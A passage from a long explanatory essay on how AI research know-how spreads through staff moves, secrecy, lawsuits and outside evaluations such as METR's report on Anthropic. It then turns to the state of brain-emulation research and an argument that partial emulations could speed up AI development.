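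Anthropic is probably the best-known case of people taking this kind of experience to a new company. Former OpenAI staff founded it in early 2021, among them Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. In December 2021 it described language models with up to 52 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which had started about half a year before Anthropic without anyone who had built GPT-3, announced its 20-billion-parameter model in February 2022. The founders' experience presumably helped Anthropic, but it had also raised $124 million by May 2021, while EleutherAI depended on donated chips, so the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from that of funding.

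### How many people move

Meta reportedly offered a single researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026) in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Even a short stay can be enough to pass on knowledge. The Moscow physicist who taught the Glasgow group to measure sapphire needed only two visits of about a week.

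People who return to an old employer bring back what they learned elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Barret Zoph, left in January 2026, rejoined OpenAI, and by June was leaving OpenAI for a second time. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines that summer and was also reportedly returning to OpenAI, to work on AI systems that help improve later ones.

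Google DeepMind has had the most prominent departures. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. In August its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior researchers left to found a company. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 people joined DeepMind for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about 2 to 1. In 2025, it was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

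These ratios depend on hiring as well as departures, so they don't show how much knowledge is leaving. If a laboratory loses 100 people every year and cuts hiring from 1,200 people to 200, its ratio falls from 12 to 2. Where people go is more informative. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, about three in five joined one of three direct competitors (25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI).

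Zeki also found a net loss of expertise in language models and related systems, because 19.2 per cent of leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6 per cent of joiners. But the number of specialists may have risen. If two people joined for each one who left, 100 leavers would have included about 19 specialists, and the 200 joiners about 31. Even so, DeepMind may have lost experience, since the joiners hadn't necessarily trained a large model before.

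### Fewer papers after the move

Economists have better data on moves from universities to companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to confidential US employment records. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. To study the effect of moving to a company, they compared researchers who left a university for a company with similar researchers who moved between universities. Both groups were willing to change jobs, which makes them more alike than movers and stayers would be.

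Three years after the move, the researchers in industry were writing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and obtaining about 530 per cent more patents. The patent increase looks large because few academics have patents to begin with; the chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by 6 percentage points. A patent discloses the invention it protects, so the change isn't simply from openness to secrecy.

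In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed about 150,000 computer scientists through conference papers and online career profiles to test whether publishing itself leads to a job at one of six large technology companies. ICLR, a leading AI conference, publishes referees' ratings for both accepted and rejected papers. Among some 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, the economists compared accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar ratings and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Companies therefore seem to use public papers to find people who will later publish much less.

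Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers were publishing about 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track university jobs. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, as a result, about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year. They treat the number cautiously because people may write more just before a move to get hired, which would exaggerate the fall afterwards.

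The effect on research quality is less clear. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved produced more highly cited AI papers, but fewer in the rest of computer science.

None of the three studies measures what the new employer learned. The six companies that Miserocchi and colleagues studied don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the AI papers in their data predate the rise of large language models.

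### Evidence from inventors and émigrés

Research on other industries comes closer to measuring what employers learn. A 2011 study by Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal compared how often companies cited an inventor's old patents before and after hiring the inventor, using similar patents as a control. Citations rose by about 219 per cent. Almost half of the increase came from the inventors building on their own earlier work, and their share stayed high for years. Their new colleagues learned something, but much of the knowledge stayed with the inventors.

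In a 2012 study, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Bhaven Sampat examined 9,483 elite life scientists. After one of them moved away, academics at the old location cited the scientist's earlier articles about as often as before, but patents from that location cited the scientist's work less. This suggests that academics could learn from the articles, while people developing products relied more on personal contact, as the laser builders had.

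A weakness of both studies is that scientists choose where to go. They may prefer places that are already taking an interest in their subject, where citations might have risen without them. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger avoided much of this problem in a 2014 study of chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. The Nazi government had dismissed these chemists because they were Jewish, a reason unrelated to American demand for their specialities. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the effect came from new inventors entering those fields, with little sign that established ones became more productive. The émigrés seem to have influenced people's choice of field as well as the quality of their work.

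Newcomers don't always increase the output of those around them. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians in fields popular among Soviet émigrés published less after the émigrés arrived, probably because the newcomers competed with them for jobs and attention.

There seems to be no comparable study of researchers moving between leading AI companies. Patent citations would miss methods that a company keeps secret. Researchers also often join laboratories that are already doing well, so a good model released after a famous hire is weak evidence that the hire contributed to it. A convincing study would need dated records of which experiments a laboratory planned before someone arrived and which it ran afterwards.

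### Non-competes and lawsuits

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California, where many leading AI companies are based, has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley says that hiring hundreds of a rival's employees is not illegal in California, but that using confidential documents those employees took with them would be a problem.

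Michigan had a similar ban until 1985, when legislators repealed it, apparently by accident. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that after the repeal, inventors in Michigan changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in states that still did not enforce non-compete clauses. In later work, Marx and colleagues found that the repeal also drove some inventors to states where they could change employers freely. Non-competes therefore slow the spread of knowledge within a state, but can move some of it to other states.

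British courts will enforce reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding some staff in Britain to clauses lasting up to a year, on full pay. What such a wait achieves depends on how soon rivals would have learned the same thing anyway:

head start given to the rival = max(time until the rival would have learned it − waiting time, 0).

A researcher who waits a year before joining a rival can save it time by describing a method only if the rival would have needed more than a year to find that method itself. If it would have needed eighteen months, the researcher saves it six. General skill loses value more slowly, so even a long wait mostly delays the rival's gain from it. Comparing DeepMind staff who left from London with those who left from California might provide some of the missing evidence on what researchers contribute when they move.

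Companies can also sue over trade secrets, but they can't win just because a former employee remembers things. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate xAI's secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026). xAI had already revised its complaint once, and the judge did not let it try again (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). The ruling concerned what xAI had to allege about OpenAI's conduct, so it did not establish whether OpenAI learned anything from the people it hired.

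Apple sued OpenAI the following month over consumer devices rather than AI models. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged applicants to study confidential material before interviews and to bring components and prototypes with them. OpenAI responded that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets." If the allegations are true, OpenAI sought hardware as well as what applicants remembered.

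Knowledge of failures is particularly hard to protect as a trade secret. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted in some form, proof that a process will not work can be a trade secret. But a company uses this information by not running an experiment, which leaves no sign in its product.

### Publishing later, or not at all

Companies have more control over their papers than over staff moves. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 in March 2023 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The same month, Anthropic said it generally does not publish research that would advance AI capabilities. DeepMind continued to publish more than either company, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically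 sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

An embargo delays publication but does little to stop departing staff from telling a new employer about a discovery. A DeepMind researcher who joins a rival two months after a discovery could share the news four months before the embargo ends. Secrecy may also make such departures more likely. According to Nolan, Zeki's founder noted that DeepMind's position in the hiring market worsened as it tightened its rules. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were the cause, since current and former staff also blamed rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

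Secrecy can also make recruits more expensive. Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that industry jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20 per cent lower, so a company that forbids publication would have to pay about 25 per cent more. That increase is small for a company already offering tens of millions of dollars, but it matters more to a start-up.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

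Knowledge can also leave a company through outside evaluators, who need to see confidential data. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

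Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. METR had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

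Anthropic's reason is plausible. METR saw how much computing power the company used in each area of training, how its unreleased models scored and what it forecast for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions also covered the analysis of what might slow further progress. A competitor could use such information to decide how to allocate its own chips, without learning how to build anything. Anthropic did allow METR to publish the main conclusion, which gives other developers better grounds for believing that using AI in their own research will be worthwhile.

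On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked for the full report. Anthropic refused. In the company's letter of 4 December, White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day that a reason not to publish the material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He asked for a copy by 11 December.

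Sharing a report's redacted pages in confidence risks a leak. If fifteen people read them and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much the pages would help a competitor, which outsiders can't judge without reading them.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A month before METR's report came out, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It did not say what the information was.

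ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this account. Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

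Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell which side is right. Both could be partly right, since the same facts about how a model behaves or how a company monitors it can help an evaluator identify a danger and also help a competitor. The researchers also fear that communications about the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement at OpenAI. If so, staff may now be more careful with information that could help competitors, but also slower to tell evaluators about a problem.

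### When AI systems do the research

Experienced staff would matter less if AI systems could do their work. METR's staff guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If the pace of progress has doubled, the speed-up makes up half of current progress, so AI contributes about 40 per cent of the total. The rest still comes from people, chips and other inputs.

So far the companies have kept hiring. According to Zeki's figures, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI since 2022. These are averages over several years, so growth could have slowed recently. Axios reports that some researchers expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI takes over more of the work, and want to earn what they can before then.

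AI agents could most easily replace a new colleague's knowledge of what failed. A laboratory that can test ten approaches at once doesn't need the colleague to rule out five of them, although doing so would still halve the computing power it uses. That saving is small when each test takes little computing power. But even the richest companies can't repeat full-scale training runs freely, so someone still has to choose which approach to use, and a person who has seen how such choices turned out remains valuable. This may be why companies bid so much for a few people while automating the work of many others.

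Faster research also makes specific knowledge go out of date sooner. If research moves twice as fast as before, a researcher who waits out a one-year non-compete misses as much progress as two years used to bring.

Automation may also put more of this knowledge in writing. People often forget or never record why they dropped an idea, but a company can have its AI agents log every experiment, including the failures. That would reduce what the company loses when a researcher resigns, but it would also make its files more useful to a thief.

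## Brain mapping: how tools and confidence have spread so far

Scientists who map brains usually publish their methods, often with the images, software and finished maps, whereas AI companies withhold methods that already work. But nobody has emulated a brain, so a laboratory that wants to do so has no evidence of success like the porcelain cups Europe's potters could hold or the o1 exam scores DeepSeek could see. It can only look at other people's progress on parts of the problem and judge whether those parts can be combined into a working emulation.

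### Scanning a brain and learning its rules

To emulate a brain, researchers need to know its structure, meaning which neurons it contains and where they meet at synapses, the junctions through which they signal to one another. Researchers also need to know how each neuron turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and how experience changes the neurons.

To map structure, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes. The finished map is called a connectome. To learn the rules, researchers must record neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron is active. They can also use light to switch one neuron on and watch how others respond.

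Electron microscopy and recordings of brain activity can't replace each other. An electron micrograph shows a synapse but very little about its receptors or the neuron's ion channels, so it doesn't reveal how strongly one neuron affects the next. A recording may show two neurons firing together without showing whether one drives the other or a third drives both. Scanning is also easier to scale up, because researchers can store preserved tissue for years before imaging it, but they have to record a living brain while it works, through any tissue in the way.

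*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

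The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, says that an emulation must at minimum include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types and run on the timescale of neural firing. Meeting this standard makes a model a candidate but doesn't show that it is accurate.

The table combines the report's figures with those in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025). The last column gives the largest share of neurons that anyone had recorded individually by October 2025.

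| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete, in both sexes | 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Almost none |

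The larval zebrafish has the best recordings of neural activity but no finished connectome. The fruit fly has finished connectomes, but its individual neurons are hard to record because air-filled tubes in its brain scatter light.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

In 1986, after 15 years of work, John White and colleagues published a map of the wiring of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was not powerful enough for the task, so they traced the neurons by hand in coloured ink on printed micrographs. The map combined parts of several worms.

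Anyone could now look up the worm's connections, but modellers made little progress for decades. In the late 1990s researchers planned comprehensive models but never built them. A 2005 project simulated the worm's movements but had to use machine learning to estimate electrical properties that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a community project that began around 2011, made a virtual worm crawl, though signals ran only from its neurons to its body. In 2024 a model called BAAIWorm added signals from the body back to the neurons and reproduced the worm's zigzag path, using 136 of the 300 neurons. Schons imagines a critic complaining that there is "still no convincing digital worm".

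A 2023 experiment suggests one reason. Researchers switched on individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also communicate through molecules that spread outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for the largest group of these molecules, the neuropeptides.

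Another approach trains a neural network to predict a worm's brain activity from past recordings, without modelling the biology. With data from 284 worms, the best networks could predict about 20 time steps ahead. Reaching 180 steps would require data from roughly 8,400 worms.

Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, concludes from the worm's history that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The 2023 measurements support this better than the history does. The early modelling projects had little money, and they all lacked the same data because nobody could switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. As with Beams's centrifuges, the failures were not independent, so they are weak evidence about feasibility.

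### Models built on the fly's wiring

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Its members did not have to scan a fly, because another team had released images of a whole brain in 2018. That team needed 11.2 hours of human work to trace each neuron. At that rate, and with 2,000 working hours in a year, the whole brain would have taken

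139,255 × 11.2 / 2,000 ≈ 780 person-years.

With automated tracing, the consortium needed about 33 person-years of proofreading.

Philip Shiu and colleagues then used the map to model almost the whole brain. They set the effect of one neuron on another by a simple rule:

effect = W × number of synapses × (+1 if excitatory, −1 if inhibitory).

The signs of the connections came from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The modellers adjusted only W, a single number for the whole brain, using what was already known about feeding circuits. The model predicted which neurons respond to certain sensory stimuli and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. This is good evidence that a fly's wiring carries a lot of information about what its circuits do, though the tests covered only a few behaviours. The model had about 127,400 neurons, or 91 per cent of the total, which is enough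 to count as a whole brain in one edition of the State of Brain Emulation report (at least 90 per cent) but not in the web edition (at least 95 per cent).

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system, using earlier, partial maps. They didn't know the neurons' electrical properties, so they found suitable values by training the model to detect motion in film clips. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay criticising later claims, says the model's predictions matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. But the modellers had to know what the circuit was for before they could train the model. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT, points out that nobody knows this for most of the brain.

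Two results in 2026 added the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June a team published a connectome of a female's brain and cord together, with about 160,000 neurons, and made it free online, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). A male's followed in September, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Anyone can explore it with Neuroglancer, a free viewer created by Januszewski and Jain's group at Google.

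Within days, software engineers were training the male connectome to play the video game *Doom*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A proofread version was already public in 2025, so publicity probably prompted these experiments more than access to the data did. Similarly, the GPT-3 paper attracted little notice until people saw demonstrations.

### How expansion microscopy left the laboratory

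An ordinary light microscope cannot separate points less than about 300 nanometres apart, which is too coarse for tracing densely packed neurons. Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT overcame this limit by enlarging the tissue. The researchers infused the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in disposable nappies, anchored the tissue's molecules to the gel, softened the tissue chemically and added water. The gel swelled evenly and pulled the molecules apart. Expanding a sample k times in each direction lets the microscope separate points that were originally about 300/k nanometres apart, which is 75 nanometres for fourfold expansion and 15 for twentyfold.

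Boyden and two graduate students, Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg, published the expansion microscopy method in 2015 and reported a resolution of about 70 nanometres. The method works on conventional microscopes (Vo, Xu and colleagues, *Expansion microscopy*, 2026), so other laboratories could try it cheaply. According to FocalPlane, a microscopy website, adoption became easier once researchers adapted the method to the conventional antibodies that many biologists use to label proteins.

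Written instructions for the technique followed. *Expansion microscopy*, a page from Boyden's laboratory, the Synthetic Neurobiology Group, lists separate protocols for clinical specimens and roundworms. The 2022 worm protocol is 63 pages long, far longer than anything the early laser builders had to work from.

People who knew the method also moved to other institutions. Tillberg went to the Janelia Research Campus, which later led the male fly project, and Chen went to the Broad Institute, according to the American Society for Cell Biology. Jae-Byum Chang, a former postdoctoral researcher in Boyden's group, now leads a laboratory in South Korea that has expanded whole mouse embryos. Ons M'Saad, who developed a variant that makes light microscopy comparable to electron microscopy, is affiliated with both Yale and the company Panluminate, according to State of Brain Emulation Report's *Contributors*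 (2025). Malaria researchers in countries with few expensive microscopes can attend workshops in Africa, Asia and South America.

The McGovern Institute's *Ten years of bigger samples, better views* counts hundreds of papers that use the method. The institute is Boyden's own, and the outside groups the article describes, in Germany and South Korea, both collaborated with him, so it doesn't show how well strangers do with the protocols alone. But one laboratory could hardly have trained hundreds of others in person, so many groups presumably learned mostly from documents or from people who had themselves learned that way. Nobody in the TEA laser study managed this. The advantages these groups had over the laser builders were that they already owned the microscope, lost little when an attempt failed, and could see whether a sample had swollen.

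The method has spread faster in general biology than in brain mapping. By October 2025 no one had used it to produce a complete connectome labelled with molecules, which is what modellers most want from it. Expansion is still unreliable in the roundworm, the animal whose wiring researchers know best, because of its tough outer layer. Even a perfect result would describe a dead brain, so it would give better clues about how the synapses worked but would not record their activity.

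### The mouse and the cost of confidence

In 2025 a large American collaboration published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The volume has nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain but makes up 0.2 per cent of the mouse's.

This result made a complete mouse connectome look more achievable, but the highest cost estimate is still more than a hundred times the lowest. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading ($100–300 per neuron). Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer software makes proofreading about as cheap as imaging for volumes of a cubic millimetre. If that held for the whole brain, the total would fall to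 $400–600 million. But Schons also puts the current cost of mapping a mouse neuron at more than $1,000, or over $70 billion for 70 million neurons. The difference between these estimates depends mostly on software that no one has tested on a whole mammalian brain.

Nobody seems to have asked the same experts before and after each milestone, so it is hard to tell how much each one changed their minds about emulation itself. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says scientists now consider emulating a human brain "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. The institute builds brain models and one of its scientists co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation report, so it is not a neutral source on what researchers think. Among the researchers the McGovern Institute interviewed, Fiete thinks transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible,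 while Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how anyone would do it. Deng says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole brain emulation, while people in Boston give him suspicious looks. These researchers and audiences can all read the same papers, so they disagree about what the results imply.

Funding gives slightly firmer evidence of confidence. Researchers mapping mouse brains are now working on volumes of 10 cubic millimetres, so someone was confident enough in the scanning to pay for a tenfold increase. The BRAIN Initiative, an American government programme, helped pay for the female fly connectome of 2026. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, reviewed several grant applications that proposed connecting a fly's connectome to a virtual body. Those proposals needed the fly map and were probably influenced by Shiu's model. Even so, Zanichelli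 and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### The Human Brain Project

Funders can also commit large sums before anyone has shown that a goal is feasible. In 2005 the neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland to build a digital model of a rodent's brain, and in 2009 he said that a detailed model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013, with related goals and a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade. At the time, the roundworm was the only animal whose connectome researchers had completely mapped, and nobody had a convincing emulation of the worm.

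In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management. A mediation committee largely agreed with them the following year, and the project shifted towards building shared databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without producing the human brain model Markram had predicted. Blue Brain did produce partial models of rat brains, one with 4.2 million neurons. Its staff had to infer most of the connections, because no one had mapped more than about a cubic millimetre of any rodent's brain. Schons concludes that the effort produced useful tools and data but that several of its original goals proved harder than expected.

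A big budget is poor evidence of feasibility, because a funder who thinks a working model of the human brain would be worth €100 billion has reason to spend €1 billion on anything better than a 1 per cent chance of getting one. The project's disappointing outcome is also poor evidence against emulation, since the project lacked the data an emulation needs. The outcome does show that an announcement made with unjustified confidence can raise money without giving other researchers knowledge that the goal is feasible.

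### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding beside a flickering picture of its brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon had built the system largely from published parts, including Shiu's model of the fly brain and a virtual fly body called NeuroMechFly. Shiu was by then Eon's head of engineering.

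*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model passed on the activity of a few hand-picked neurons every 15 milliseconds, and the system translated it into commands such as "turn left" or "groom". The virtual body already had controllers that could carry out those commands. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

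Brunton's team connected the simulated connectome of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them, and the combination walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might walk.

Some invented numbers show why the video should have changed few experts' minds. Suppose an expert gives a 0.1 chance that a model captures how a fly's brain works. A model that does will certainly walk, but one that doesn't has a 0.9 chance of walking too. Seeing it walk raises the expert's credence only to

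0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11.

A better test would ask the model to predict what happens when someone silences a neuron that the modellers have never studied. If a faithful model passes with probability 0.8 and an unfaithful one with probability 0.05, a pass raises the credence to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and preferred to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, had warned the company not to announce an upload without very good evidence. The engineering may still be useful to others. The video reached millions of people, some of whom presumably came away more confident than the evidence justified.

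### What nobody has shown in a mammal

No one has mapped a complete mammalian brain or recorded all of its neurons at work. Recording looks harder than mapping, and Schons thinks researchers may not record a whole mouse brain at this level of detail until late this century, if ever. Computing power is a smaller worry, although the largest test, a simplified model at human scale, needed about 14,000 graphics chips and still ran 120 times slower than a real brain. The model could not follow any real person's wiring because nobody has a map of it.

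Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around the recording problem. Researchers would first learn how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where they can hope to measure both. They would then scan a mammal's brain, including the molecules at its synapses, and infer how its neurons behave. The first step requires structure and activity data from the same animal, and Google has released a preliminary dataset of this kind for one larval zebrafish.

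No one knows yet whether the inference will work. In one early test, a model that predicted brain activity in a larval zebrafish did no better after more training on two other fish. One test is weak evidence, but a relationship that didn't hold from one fish to another would be unlikely to hold from fish to mice. It is also unknown which details a faithful emulation can leave out. If hormones, neuropeptides or non-neuronal cells matter as much as synapses, a connectome would supply a smaller share of what a modeller needs.

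Hiroshima convinced governments within days that a bomb could work. No single result is likely to do the same for brain emulation soon, because each plausible milestone would answer only part of the question. A complete mouse connectome would prove that people can scan a mammal's brain, but not that they can turn the map into a working emulation. If a fly emulation passed demanding tests, it would prove that people can learn the rules of a small brain, but they might still be unable to do so for a brain whose neurons they can't record. Researchers also have no agreed test for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation among the field's main problems, and Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed definitions and criteria for success. Without agreed criteria, even a group that had emulated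 a fly could struggle to convince others.

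## The argument that brain emulation research would speed up AI

Brain emulation may stay half finished for decades, with better maps and models every few years but no working emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), the essay that raised the worry about stimulus diffusion, argues that this stage is the dangerous one. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about AI. Its author is apparently Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on AI alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match people's. The author claims no expertise in neuroscience and describes these opinions as mostly recent.

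### Six premises

The case has six premises, and each could fail separately.

1. A faithful emulation of a human being would be extremely valuable. It would start with human values, could think fast and improve its own mind, and might be able to stop other AI systems from destroying humanity.
2. The only practical route to one passes through partial brain emulations, programs that reproduce some of what makes a human brain so capable.
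3. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of its cortex, the outer layer that does much of the learning and reasoning.
4. The methods, the tools and the knowledge that they work will spread, through staff who change jobs and through stimulus diffusion.
5. AI developers are better equipped than emulation researchers to turn such pieces into powerful systems, partly because they don't need the result to be human.
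6. A project that makes real progress is much more likely to stop partway than to finish.

If the six premises are right, emulation research usually helps AI developers without producing the emulation that might have justified it. The author calls this harmful because they also believe superhuman AI would most likely wipe out humanity. A reader who doubts that belief can accept all six premises and still welcome the research.

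The essay uses "partial brain emulation" broadly. The term covers a very accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron, even though it could not speak or think, as well as the tools and knowledge needed to make one. The argument is about projects that aim to emulate a whole brain because they have to produce partial emulations, while the author thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce anything so useful soon.

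The premise about the route rests on some aspects of the brain being much harder to study than others. Some regions are easy to reach and others lie deep, some processes take milliseconds and others days, and some types of cell are rare. The author thinks it very unlikely, though possible in theory, that a project would spend 95 per cent of its time building a scanner and then get all its data at once. The history of brain mapping supports that judgement, since researchers mapped a worm's wiring decades before a fly's and still haven't completely mapped a mouse's.

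According to the essay, solving anywhere between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad". Some invented numbers show what this implies. Suppose a project has a 0.02 chance of finishing and a 0.30 chance of stopping partway with something AI developers can use, and otherwise produces nothing. A project that finishes also passes through the partial stage, so if a full emulation brings a benefit B and a leaked partial one does harm H, the expected effect is

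0.02 × B − (0.02 + 0.30) × H.

This is positive only if B is more than 16 times H. But if AI developers could use the partial result in only one case in ten, the threshold drops to 1.6. The result therefore depends heavily on how useful a partial brain emulation would be to them.

### Sealed projects and blind copies

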